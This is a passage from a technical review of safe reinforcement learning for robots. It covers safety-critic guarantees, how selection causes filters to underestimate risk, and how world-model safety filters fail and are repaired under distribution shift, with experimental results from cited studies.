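4. In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

Under the policy on which the critic was trained, the risk of a state can't exceed ε. That risk is the average of the risks of the actions the filtered policy might execute there, and the filter executes only actions with Q̂ ≤ ε. Since the critic is exact, each of those actions has a true risk Q ≤ ε, so their average is also at most ε.

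The argument fails where it replaces the estimate Q̂ with the true risk Q. If estimates can be too low by up to e, the argument proves only that the risk is at most ε + e. With a limit of 10% and an accumulated error of 10 percentage points, the guaranteed bound rises from 10% to 20%. A critic that never underestimates risk would restore the original bound. The third assumption matters for the same reason, since estimates may be inaccurate for situations missing from the data.

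SQRL also applies its critic to new task policies, where the proof depends on the second assumption. Suppose that an action has a 5% chance of immediate failure, and that the old policy would never fail afterwards. The critic scores the action at 5%, so a 10% threshold allows it. A new policy could take an action with the same risk on all 60 steps, and its total risk would be about 95%, even though each score was correct for the old policy.

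The second assumption rules out such gambles by requiring that any action that can fail immediately does so with a probability above the threshold. An exact critic then vetoes every such action, and no filtered policy ever fails. With discounting, the probability has to exceed ε/γ, because the critic discounts even a next-step failure by γ. Many ordinary accidents don't meet this assumption, including the delivery robot's fall in the dry corridor, whose 2% probability is above zero but below the 10% limit.

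### SQRL's experiments

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks without making these assumptions. They trained the critic on an easier version of each task, then used it while the agent learned a harder one. In the navigation task with the lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time. A four-legged robot that had trained at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and about three times as often without a safety critic. In the third task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. With SQRL, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method tested, but it was sometimes too cautious, and the same learning algorithm performed the task better without a critic.

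With the default threshold of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.7, an accurate critic vetoes an action that is certain to cause failure only if the failure is at most six steps away. The four-legged robot's episodes lasted 500 steps, so the proof implies very little about how often it should fall in a whole episode, and the 5% is purely an experimental result. The low discount factor does limit the accumulated error to b/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 times the bias in each target, compared with 20 times at γ = 0.95.

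### Bounds for learned safety value functions

Recent work allows for a bounded error in the critic instead of assuming the critic is exact. Much of it uses neural networks to approximate Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, in which a state's value is the worst safety margin along the best available path. A state is unsafe if its value is zero or less, so an overestimate can cause a false pass, as an underestimate can with a risk score.

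Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove that the error in the value is at most

α + ρ × (remaining time)

where α is the largest error in the values at the end of the time horizon and ρ is the largest residual anywhere. If the margin is a distance and the residual can reach 1 cm per second, the margin can be wrong by 10 cm with ten seconds left, in addition to α. The growth is linear, as it is for a constant bias without discounting. To establish ρ, a solver searches the whole domain for a point where the residual is too large. If it finds one, the network trains on more examples from nearby and the search starts again. The resulting bound is rigorous, but the search is computationally expensive, and the published case study has only two state quantities, position and velocity.

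A positive residual can make the learned value too high, while a negative one only makes the filter more cautious. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the residual never exceeds δ, the learned value is too high by at most δ times the remaining time. Standard training penalises both signs equally, and in the paper's tests two standard methods violated the conditions for a cautious value function at 25% to 52% of sampled states. ConDR trains the residual to stay slightly below zero, which reduced violations to between 1% and 3% of states.

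The value functions then served as safety filters. One task simulated a pursuit between two aircraft, with every run starting from a state that a grid calculation had confirmed as safe. The pursued aircraft collided in 17.8% of runs without a filter, 4.6% with the standard DeepReach method and none with ConDR. Both filters intervened on about 5% of steps. In a task with three vehicles and nine state variables, collisions fell from 12.6% with DeepReach to 4.2% with ConDR, and the number of interventions was again almost the same. Making DeepReach's threshold stricter could also eliminate collisions in the aircraft task, but required 60% to 80% more interventions than ConDR.

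ConDR still doesn't guarantee safety. Its bound requires the residual to stay below δ everywhere, and for large systems Givens and colleagues can check only a sample. With 200,000 sampled points, they can be 99.9% confident that the residual stays below δ in 99% of the sampled region, but a robot's path may run through the remaining 1%. When they modeled the aircraft pursuit with six state variables instead of three, ConDR's filter allowed collisions in 2.1% of runs against a simple pursuer and 7.8% against a stronger one, even though the runs started from states confirmed to be safe.

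Engineers can also measure the accumulated error by comparing predictions with outcomes. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara and Yang, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the gap between the learned value of a state and the safety the robot achieves from that state when it follows its learned safe policy. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) uses a similar bound to shrink the learned safe set until, with high confidence, at most a chosen fraction of its states are unsafe.

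*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the filter while the robot is running. After each step, it compares the critic's prediction with a target computed from the new observation. Because this target includes the critic's value for the new state, an error shared by both predictions largely cancels. In a long chain with γ = 0.95 and a bias of 0.005 per step, the prediction would be wrong by 0.10 but would differ from the target by only 0.005.

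### Repairing an almost-safe value function

If a learned value function is wrong in only a few places, engineers can correct those places instead of training it again. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, present a method called HJ-Patch, which needs a model of the robot's motion and a grid of states:

1. Select the grid points near the boundary of the learned safe set.
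2. At each point, calculate whether the best control can stop the safety margin from shrinking under the worst disturbance.
3. If it can't, lower the value at that point.
4. Check the neighbours of every point that changed, and repeat until nothing near the boundary changes.

The fourth step is needed because values depend on one another, much as in bootstrapping, so lowering the value of one state can show that a neighbouring state is unsafe too. Tonkens and colleagues prove that, if the process converges, it leaves the largest part of the original safe set in which the robot can remain indefinitely, up to the resolution of the grid. While the surroundings stay the same, no update wrongly marks more states as safe. HJ-Patch can't correct false vetoes, because it never enlarges the safe set. A related method, RefineCBF, can correct both kinds of error, but it has to update the whole grid.

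In one simulation, a wheeled robot detected obstacles as it drove and had to update its value function in time to avoid them. HJ-Patch kept it safe in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor, and a communication delay may explain the one collision. RefineCBF was fast enough only on a graphics processor, and recomputing the value function from scratch was too slow and led to collisions.

Both methods need a grid, so neither could repair the critic of a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They also don't guarantee safety during a repair. When a new obstacle appears, the robot may already be unable to avoid a collision.

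## Why chosen actions tend to have underestimated risk

A critic whose errors average zero over all actions still underestimates the risk of every hazardous action its filter accepts, because the filter accepts such an action only when the critic scores its risk too low. Overestimates for other hazardous actions can't offset these errors, since the filter rejects those actions.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described how business decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. For the same reason, the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to be riskier than estimated. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, found the same bias whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate passes a threshold, even if they aren't looking for the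 best option. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) argues that a test that admits only strategies with an estimated cost within the budget favours those whose cost the estimator has underestimated.

### One candidate and a hundred

Suppose that the corridor floor is wet and every way of entering the corridor has a true risk of 20%. The critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the limit is 10%. A candidate action passes only if its score is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens about 2.3% of the time. A filter that tests one candidate and otherwise brakes will rarely send the robot into the corridor. But if the filter draws 100 candidates with independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is

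1 − (1 − 0.0228)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

| Candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Lowest score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 21% | 12.3% |
| 30 | 50% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 7.5% |

The true risk is 20% in every row. Adding candidates makes the robot more likely to enter the corridor instead of braking, even though no action becomes more dangerous.

A short formula gives the size of the underestimate. If the true risk of a candidate lies z standard deviations above the limit, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors, the critic underestimates the candidates that pass by an average of

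σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the case z = 1, where the average error is about 1.53σ. In the corridor z is 2, which gives 2.37σ, or about 12 percentage points. The candidates that pass therefore score about 8% on average. The further a hazard lies above the limit, the less often it passes, but the more misleading its score is when it does.

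Conformal calibration doesn't prevent chosen actions from having underestimated risk. If a threshold accepts 2% of hazardous actions and the filter tests 100 of them with independent scores, at least one passes 87% of the time.

The effect is weaker when the candidates differ in true risk. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. For the critic with 5-point errors, these figures imply that the lowest of three scores is on average 4.2 points too low if the true risks are equal, 2.7 points if they are 5 points apart, and 0.35 points if they are 15 points apart. In the last case, the lowest score belongs to the safest action 98% of the time. Drawing more candidates is therefore useful when some are much safer than the rest, but the lowest score underestimates risk most when all are similarly risky.

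Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. Suppose that the true risks of actions at wet junctions average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as that of the critic's error. The best estimate for an action that scores 8% is then halfway between 8% and 20%, or 14%, and the filter blocks it. Selection creates no further bias, because 14% is already the average true risk of the actions with that score. But to make this adjustment, the operators have to know how risky such actions usually are.

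### Errors of similar actions

The 90% figure assumes independent errors, but the actions a policy proposes in the same state are often similar, so the critic's errors on them tend to be similar too. If the critic's errors on any two candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes falls from 90% to about 38%. With a correlation of 0.9 it is about 10%, and if all the errors are identical it is 2.3%, the same as for a single candidate.

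Correlated errors limit how much danger a search adds, but they don't make the critic more accurate or prevent the false passes that would have happened without a search. When the shared part of the error is large and negative, nearly all the candidates pass, and the filter would have accepted a hazardous action even on the first draw.

### Filters that search for a low score

Several algorithms search among candidates in this way. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) draw 100 actions from the policy and execute the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. They deliberately train the critic to overestimate risk, which counteracts the selection bias. In the example with 100 independent errors, the overestimate would need to be about 12.5 percentage points to bring the lowest score back to the true 20%. They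 also set a stricter threshold after a round of training with more failures. This correction relies on observed outcomes, so low scores can't distort it in the same way.

SQRL uses an action's risk score only to check whether it passes the threshold, unless no candidate passes, in which case the filter picks the one with the lowest score. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that takes the most valuable action within the risk limit, or the action with the lowest score if none is within it. A filter could also make small random changes to a vetoed action and execute the variant with the lowest score. The variants would be similar and their errors strongly correlated, so each extra variant should add less bias than an unrelated candidate would.

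Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured the effect of generating more candidate movements in simulated robot manipulation tasks. At each decision, a policy generated up to 75 short movements, and a simulator predicted whether each would violate a safety constraint, for example by touching a person's hand. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate. In one condition, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the objects' positions. The selection rule in that condition discarded every movement with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the best predicted progress.

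On the same recorded decisions, the rule selected a movement that actually violated a constraint 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. These counts exclude decisions where no candidate passed. A larger set is more likely to contain a passing candidate, so part of the increase probably comes from decisions where the rule would have rejected all of the first five, as in the corridor.

Extra candidates still reduced violations overall. In complete episodes, the robot weighed predicted safety and predicted progress equally instead of applying a strict filter. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated about four fifths of the possible improvement. In some tasks, however, more candidates led to more violations. In one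 group of tasks near people, the share rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75, although Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it shows the effect clearly.

Another approach is to choose at random among the candidates, with higher probabilities for better scores, so that a single overrated movement doesn't always win. In the experiment with 75 candidates, the best setting for each kind of error reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2%, from 9.5% to 7.2% and from 9.8% to 8.2%. No single setting was best for every kind of error. The experiment used artificial errors in a simulator, and the errors of a learned critic may be more strongly correlated between candidates.

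*Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains when a larger search helps a planner that uses a learned world model. If prediction errors are small compared with the gap between good and bad plans, the planner fails mainly because it never tried a good plan, so more candidates help. If the errors are large, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is usually the one whose cost the model underestimates most, and a larger search mainly lowers the predicted cost. The analysis assumes that the errors are independent of the true costs.

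### Training a policy under the filter

Searching among candidates affects only the current decision, so the policy will propose the same mix of actions next time. Training a policy for reward is slower, but it can change what the policy proposes. Suppose there are 100 ways through the wet corridor, each with a true risk of 20%, and the critic wrongly scores two of them below 10%. A policy that picks among them at random proposes one of those two on 2% of its attempts. Every other attempt ends in a veto and a detour, so training moves the policy towards the two that pass. Eventually its first proposal may pass every time.

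Correlated errors offer less protection here, because a policy can learn to enter a whole region where the critic's risk scores are too low. If the critic keeps learning, falls in that region should raise its scores. But SQRL keeps the critic fixed while the policy learns a new task, so new falls don't correct its errors.

Policies can exploit low estimates even when no filter vetoes their actions. Many algorithms train a policy to maximise

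estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − d)

where d is the cost limit and λ is a penalty weight. The algorithm raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it while the estimated cost is below. Methods that alternate between updating the policy and updating λ are called primal-dual. An underestimate does harm twice in such a method, by making a costly action look attractive and by reducing the penalty for cost.

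Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this underestimation in off-policy learning, where the algorithm reuses data from earlier policies. Whenever λ, the weight on estimated cost, is above zero, the policy update favours actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9, which is below the true cost. Bootstrapping then carries this underestimate into the cost estimates for earlier steps.

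Wu and colleagues checked for the bias by training SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy algorithm with a cost penalty, on two simulated tasks. They approximated the true cost by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the cost limit.

### Using uncertainty in the cost estimate

Wu and colleagues' remedy starts with an ensemble, a group of cost critics with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights. The algorithm replaces the single estimate with

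average estimate + k × standard deviation between the critics

where k sets the degree of caution. An action now needs a low average and close agreement between the critics to look cheap.

In the corridor example, suppose the critics' disagreement correctly indicates the 5-point error and k is 2. The filter then adds 10 points to every score. A hazard with a true risk of 20% now passes only if the critics' average is four standard deviations too low. The chance that at least one of 100 independent candidates passes falls from 90% to about 0.3%. But an action with a true risk of 2% now scores 12% on average, and the filter rejects it about 66% of the time.

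In the experiments, setting k to 2 largely removed the underestimate, but it could keep the policy from taking actions that earn more reward. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second change, which strengthens the penalty when the cautious estimate exceeds the limit and relaxes it sooner when the estimate is within the limit. This steadied the policy, so the new data concentrated on similar behaviour and the critics agreed more closely. The method with both changes is called CAL. With k = 0.5, it led to fewer violations during training than much larger values of k did without the second change. On a navigation task with infrequent costs, however, even the cautious estimate didn't exceed the true cost early in training.

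Other methods use the same idea. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement when it learns from a fixed dataset. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four cost estimates, so one low estimate can't make an action pass. Neither rule helps if all the critics make the same mistake, which can happen because they learn from the same data.

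### Tests of newer remedies

A fixed correction can be wrong for part of the training, because the strength of the selection changes with λ. When λ is zero, estimated cost has no effect on the policy. In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit at four fixed penalty weights. Whether the cost estimates were too high or too low depended on the weight, and no fixed rule for combining two critics worked at every weight. Their method regularly compares predicted with observed costs and adjusts how many of the highest or lowest estimates it leaves out of the average.

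The bias also appears in methods that learn from fresh data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of two such methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent, significant underestimates in several environments. The paper's remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, adjusting it according to the gap between estimated and observed costs. With MICE, the bias moved close to zero and the policies violated their limits less often.

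The extra cost worked because MICE added it near known dangers. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant, the policies performed worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested a method called COX-Q on five simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs per task. COX-Q learns a distribution of possible costs and uses a cautious estimate from its upper end. By the end of training, the bias of this estimate had converged to zero, while the other off-policy methods tested, including CAL, were either too cautious or unstable.

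Early in training, though, COX-Q also underestimated costs, and its policies exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Selection may not be the only cause of this early bias, because costs were rare in these tasks and the critics had few examples to learn from. Comparing predicted with observed costs can't separate the two causes. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation limits safety more than the agent's method of exploration does.

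## Estimates for situations outside the training data

A critic can underestimate risk when it has few examples of failure. When it has no relevant examples, its estimate may bear no relation to the true risk. A state-action pair is out of distribution if the training data contain too few similar pairs to support an estimate. An out-of-distribution failure is a false veto or a false pass caused by a bad estimate for such a pair. For example, the delivery robot may have thousands of records from the top of a staircase and millions of driving forward, but none of driving forward at the top of a staircase.

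### Three kinds of distribution shift

When a robot moves to a new environment or its old one changes, the encoder may misrepresent the scene before the critic scores anything. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a world model trained on about 20 million video frames from 200 simulated tasks. Given a maze outside its training data, such a model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. A critic that relied on this picture would check for collisions with the wrong walls.

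A policy can also propose an untried action in a familiar state. The delivery robot's cameras may show an ordinary junction, but if the policy proposes a turn at twice the usual speed, the critic's training data contains no examples of what happens next.

Many filters use a critic to score a state predicted by a world model, and the prediction may not match the action's actual result. The critic's score can then be right for the predicted state and wrong for the real one. *MEND* (2026) calls a predicted latent a hallucination if the environment's true dynamics couldn't produce it. World models tend to be least reliable for actions that are rare in their training data, so their errors often occur together with the critic's own errors on unfamiliar actions.

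### Why the error can go either way

Training pushes a network's outputs towards their targets at the recorded states and actions. Many functions fit those records equally well but can differ widely elsewhere. The network's architecture, initial weights and training details determine which one it learns, and none of these factors depends on the true risk of an action that nobody has tried.

Suppose the delivery robot has only driven at 0.5 to 1 m/s, and its fall risk rises from 1% to 2% over that range. A network that extends this trend linearly estimates a 4% risk at 2 m/s. If the wheels lose their grip in fast turns and the true risk is 30%, the filter makes a false pass. Another network might fit the same records, but its estimates might rise steeply beyond 1 m/s. The filter would then veto 2 m/s even in a straight, dry corridor where that speed is harmless.

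Policies that search for low risk scores still favour actions whose risk is underestimated. World models can lower the estimates further because they tend to replace unfamiliar outcomes with familiar ones, and most recorded outcomes may be safe.

### A familiar state and an untried action

A safety critic often learns from a policy trained only to stay safe, then scores the actions of a policy meant to complete a task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this mismatch with a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The critic usually learns from the results of a safety policy practising inside a world model. That policy can avoid spills by never grasping the bag, so the training data may contain few grasps. The critic then has little basis for scoring the task policy's attempts to lift the bag.

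Their filter, LatentCBF, depends heavily on those scores. Most latent safety filters switch, which means that they either execute the task policy's action or hand control to the safety policy. LatentCBF instead samples thousands of actions and executes the one closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α × (Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

Here z is the latent, a_safe is the safety policy's action and ε is a small margin for error. Q is a safety value, and higher values are safer. With α = 0.85, an action may use at most 15% of the remaining safety margin in one step.

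Nakamura and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they used the task policy's actions in half of the practice episodes, so the critic also learns how grasping and lifting turn out. The next action in each training target comes from the same policy as the current one, so the scores for task actions partly reflect what happens if the task continues.

The second change makes the failure signal smoother. People label each image only as spilled or not spilled, and the output of a classifier trained on these labels jumps abruptly at the boundary. Until a spill is imminent, candidate actions all get nearly the same score, so the filter can't distinguish the slightly safer ones. The researchers penalise overly steep changes in the classifier's output between safe and failed latents, which requires no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the classifier's largest jump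 between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, with similar accuracy.

Each filter ran on the robot arm for 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot lifted the bag without a spill.

| Starting position | No filter | Switching filter, smooth signal | LatentCBF, ordinary signal | LatentCBF, smooth signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy always spills | 0% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
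| Task policy never spills | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task policy usually spills | 15% | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| All 60 trials | 38% | 38% | 38% | 80% |

The success rate rose from 38% (23 trials) to 80% (48 trials). All three filters prevented every spill, so they differed only in how often the robot stalled. The gain came from combining LatentCBF with the smooth signal, because the smooth signal didn't help the switching filter, and LatentCBF with the ordinary signal did no better than the unfiltered policy. Most of the gain came from one starting position, where LatentCBF steered the arm to a safe grasp in all 20 trials.

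This experiment doesn't show how much the mixed data contributed. Nakamura and colleagues tested that separately, with ten lifts in which the robot replayed a fixed, unsafe movement. Without mixed data, LatentCBF made erratic corrections and spilled sweets in two of the ten lifts, more than with mixed data. This supports their explanation, but so few lifts are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

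The correction can also move the robot into states outside the task policy's training data. LatentCBF sometimes did this in trials from the third starting position. The policy couldn't continue the task from those states, and the robot stalled in 60% of those trials.

### How an optimistic world model delays a veto

A filter with a world model predicts the next latent state and executes the proposed action if that state's safety value is above a threshold. If the model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome, the value stays high and the filter keeps accepting actions. The filter vetoes an action only once new observations make the danger clear, which may be too late.

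Suppose the delivery robot normally drives at 1 m/s and needs 0.4 m to stop. Its filter brakes 0.5 m before a wall, which leaves a margin of 0.1 m. If a slope increases its speed to 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 0.9 m to stop with the same brakes, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the world model still uses 1 m/s, the filter will trigger the veto 0.4 m too late.

The error can also enter the critic during training. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A critic trained in this model learns to rate driving into the forbidden area as safe.

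Engineers can try to detect such predictions with an uncertainty signal, a number that should rise when the model is unreliable. Hansen and Wang tested three signals that need no labels or extra training. The first measures how much a predicted latent changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model generates it, and the third compares predictions from different random seeds. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three signals rose with the prediction error. Safety filters have mostly used other signals, each of which misses some errors.

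### Disagreement between models

UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' filter, uses an ensemble of five to ten networks to predict the world model's next latent state. Their predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. The Jensen–Rényi divergence separates this disagreement from randomness that all the networks predict, such as the unpredictable bounce of a ball.

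UNISafe treats a transition as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The critic then learns to avoid these transitions in advance, just as it avoids known hazards. The threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out familiar trajectories, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The calibration guarantee therefore limits how often UNISafe flags familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses.

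Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. They compared it with LatentSafe, an earlier latent safety filter that doesn't check for unfamiliar transitions. They used two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating recorded demonstrations.

| Task policy and filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
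|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning, UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Imitation, no filter | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Imitation, LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Imitation, UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

With the imitation policy, LatentSafe led to more failures than using no filter. UNISafe reduced failures with both policies, but it replaced far more actions and left more attempts unfinished.

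Seo and colleagues used a physical robot to replay 50 recorded movements that had each toppled a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. Because every recording had ended in failure, this test measures missed hazards but not false vetoes.

The networks in UNISafe's ensemble can all make the same mistake, as ensembles of cost critics can. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction. UNISafe's disagreement score was not visibly different in the slippery zone from the rest of the map. It stayed below its threshold, and the car hit an obstacle.

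Disagreement can also fade as a prediction extends further into the future. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) compared 50-step predictions with the results of executing the same actions in a simulator. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards latents that were common in the training data. They also overestimated rewards, probably because the common latents came from successful behaviour.

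UNISafe is partly protected against this because its critic scores a path by its worst moment, so a single transition above the threshold counts against the path even if disagreement falls afterwards. But Berger and colleagues found that errors also accumulated on paths from familiar starting states, even though disagreement stayed low throughout. UNISafe's threshold would not catch those errors.

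### Distance from the data

Another signal is how far a situation lies from the training data. Density estimation measures this by fitting a probability distribution to the recorded latents and flagging any latent that has a low probability under it. Seo and colleagues compared density estimation with ensemble disagreement in a simulated driving task whose training data contained no failures. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states.

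| Signal | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent | 78% | 64% |
| Density of the latent and action together | 93% | 77% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 94% | 97% |

The latent alone is a poor guide because of the jump described above. If the world model replaces an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one, the predicted latent is close to the training data, and only the combination of starting latent and action is unusual. Including the action in the density estimate helped, but the filter still kept far fewer runs safe than the ensemble did. Cao and Bansal didn't test density estimation on the slippery zone, but it would probably miss that change too, since the car's positions and steering commands were familiar.

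### Learning from observed errors

A filter can also compare each prediction with the next observation. Adaptive conformal inference uses these comparisons to set an allowance for error while the robot is running. Ordinary conformal calibration needs exchangeable data, but this method works even if the environment changes. It repeats four steps:

1. Record the errors of past predictions.
2. Set the allowance q so that a share α_t of the recorded errors exceeds it.
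3. After the next observation, record a miss if the new error is larger than q.
4. Update α_t with the rule α_{t+1} = α_t + λ × (α − miss), where miss is 1 or 0.

Here α is the target miss rate and λ is the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the next allowance larger. A correct prediction raises α_t by 0.01. The two effects balance when one prediction in five is a miss.

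Adding up these updates over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(λT). The numerator stays bounded because a negative α_t makes the allowance infinite and rules out a miss on the next step, while an α_t above 1 guarantees a miss. With the values above and α₁ = 0.2, the difference is at most 17/T. This bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so the guarantee is little use in short episodes.

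*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* uses this procedure in a filter called ACoFi. The errors are the gaps between the critic's predictions and its later targets, counting only those where the critic overestimated safety. ACoFi adds the allowance q to the filter's threshold.

In tests on a simulated car, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both. Compared with a fixed threshold, ACoFi reduced the average number of steps below the required safety value over 16 runs of about 600 steps. The average fell from 3.8 to 2.0 with speed disturbances, from 4.8 to 1.7 with steering disturbances and from 3.4 to 2.4 with both.

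A harder task required a car to reach goals among obstacles, using only camera images. Each of the 25 runs lasted 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

Filtering itself, rather than the adaptive threshold, caused most of the loss in task performance. However, the test counted a state as unsafe when the learned critic gave it a negative safety value, not when the car hit something. If the critic overestimates safety in some region, the filter will let hazards through there and the test won't count them.

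When Cao and Bansal tested ACoFi in the slippery zone, its error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and the car hit an obstacle. The critic wrongly rated the car as getting safer, and comparing its estimates with ACoFi's target didn't reveal the mistake because the target relies on the same critic.

### Widening the range of possible states

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error of the world model directly. At each step, it calculates the distance between the latent that the model predicted and the latent that the encoder infers from the new observation. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius q. The filter then searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

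V_worst = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

Here ẑ is the predicted next latent and V is the critic's safety value. The cap q_max comes from calibration trajectories and keeps the search from reaching meaningless latents. The filter vetoes the action if V_worst is at or below the threshold.

If the latent were just a position, the delivery robot might predict that it will be 15 cm outside the zone where it can no longer stop. With recent errors of up to 5 cm, the worst case is 10 cm outside the zone, so the filter allows the action. With errors of 20 cm, the worst case is inside the zone, so the filter vetoes the action. At the start of an episode, when there are no recent errors, the filter uses the full radius q_max.

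In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal then simulated a robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one example, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new filter intervened early enough to save it.

Over many episodes with ordinary prediction errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. In tests where a changed time step or delayed observations disrupted the world model, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures in these tests but often left the task unfinished.

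They also ran 480 trials on a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of the four filters had to handle 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under three conditions:

- With familiar movements, all four filters prevented many of the failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
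- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

The replayed commands didn't change with the robot's behavior, so these trials don't show whether a task policy could have continued after an intervention. In the simulated task, the policy often couldn't continue, and the new filter also left more episodes unfinished when the world model was disrupted.

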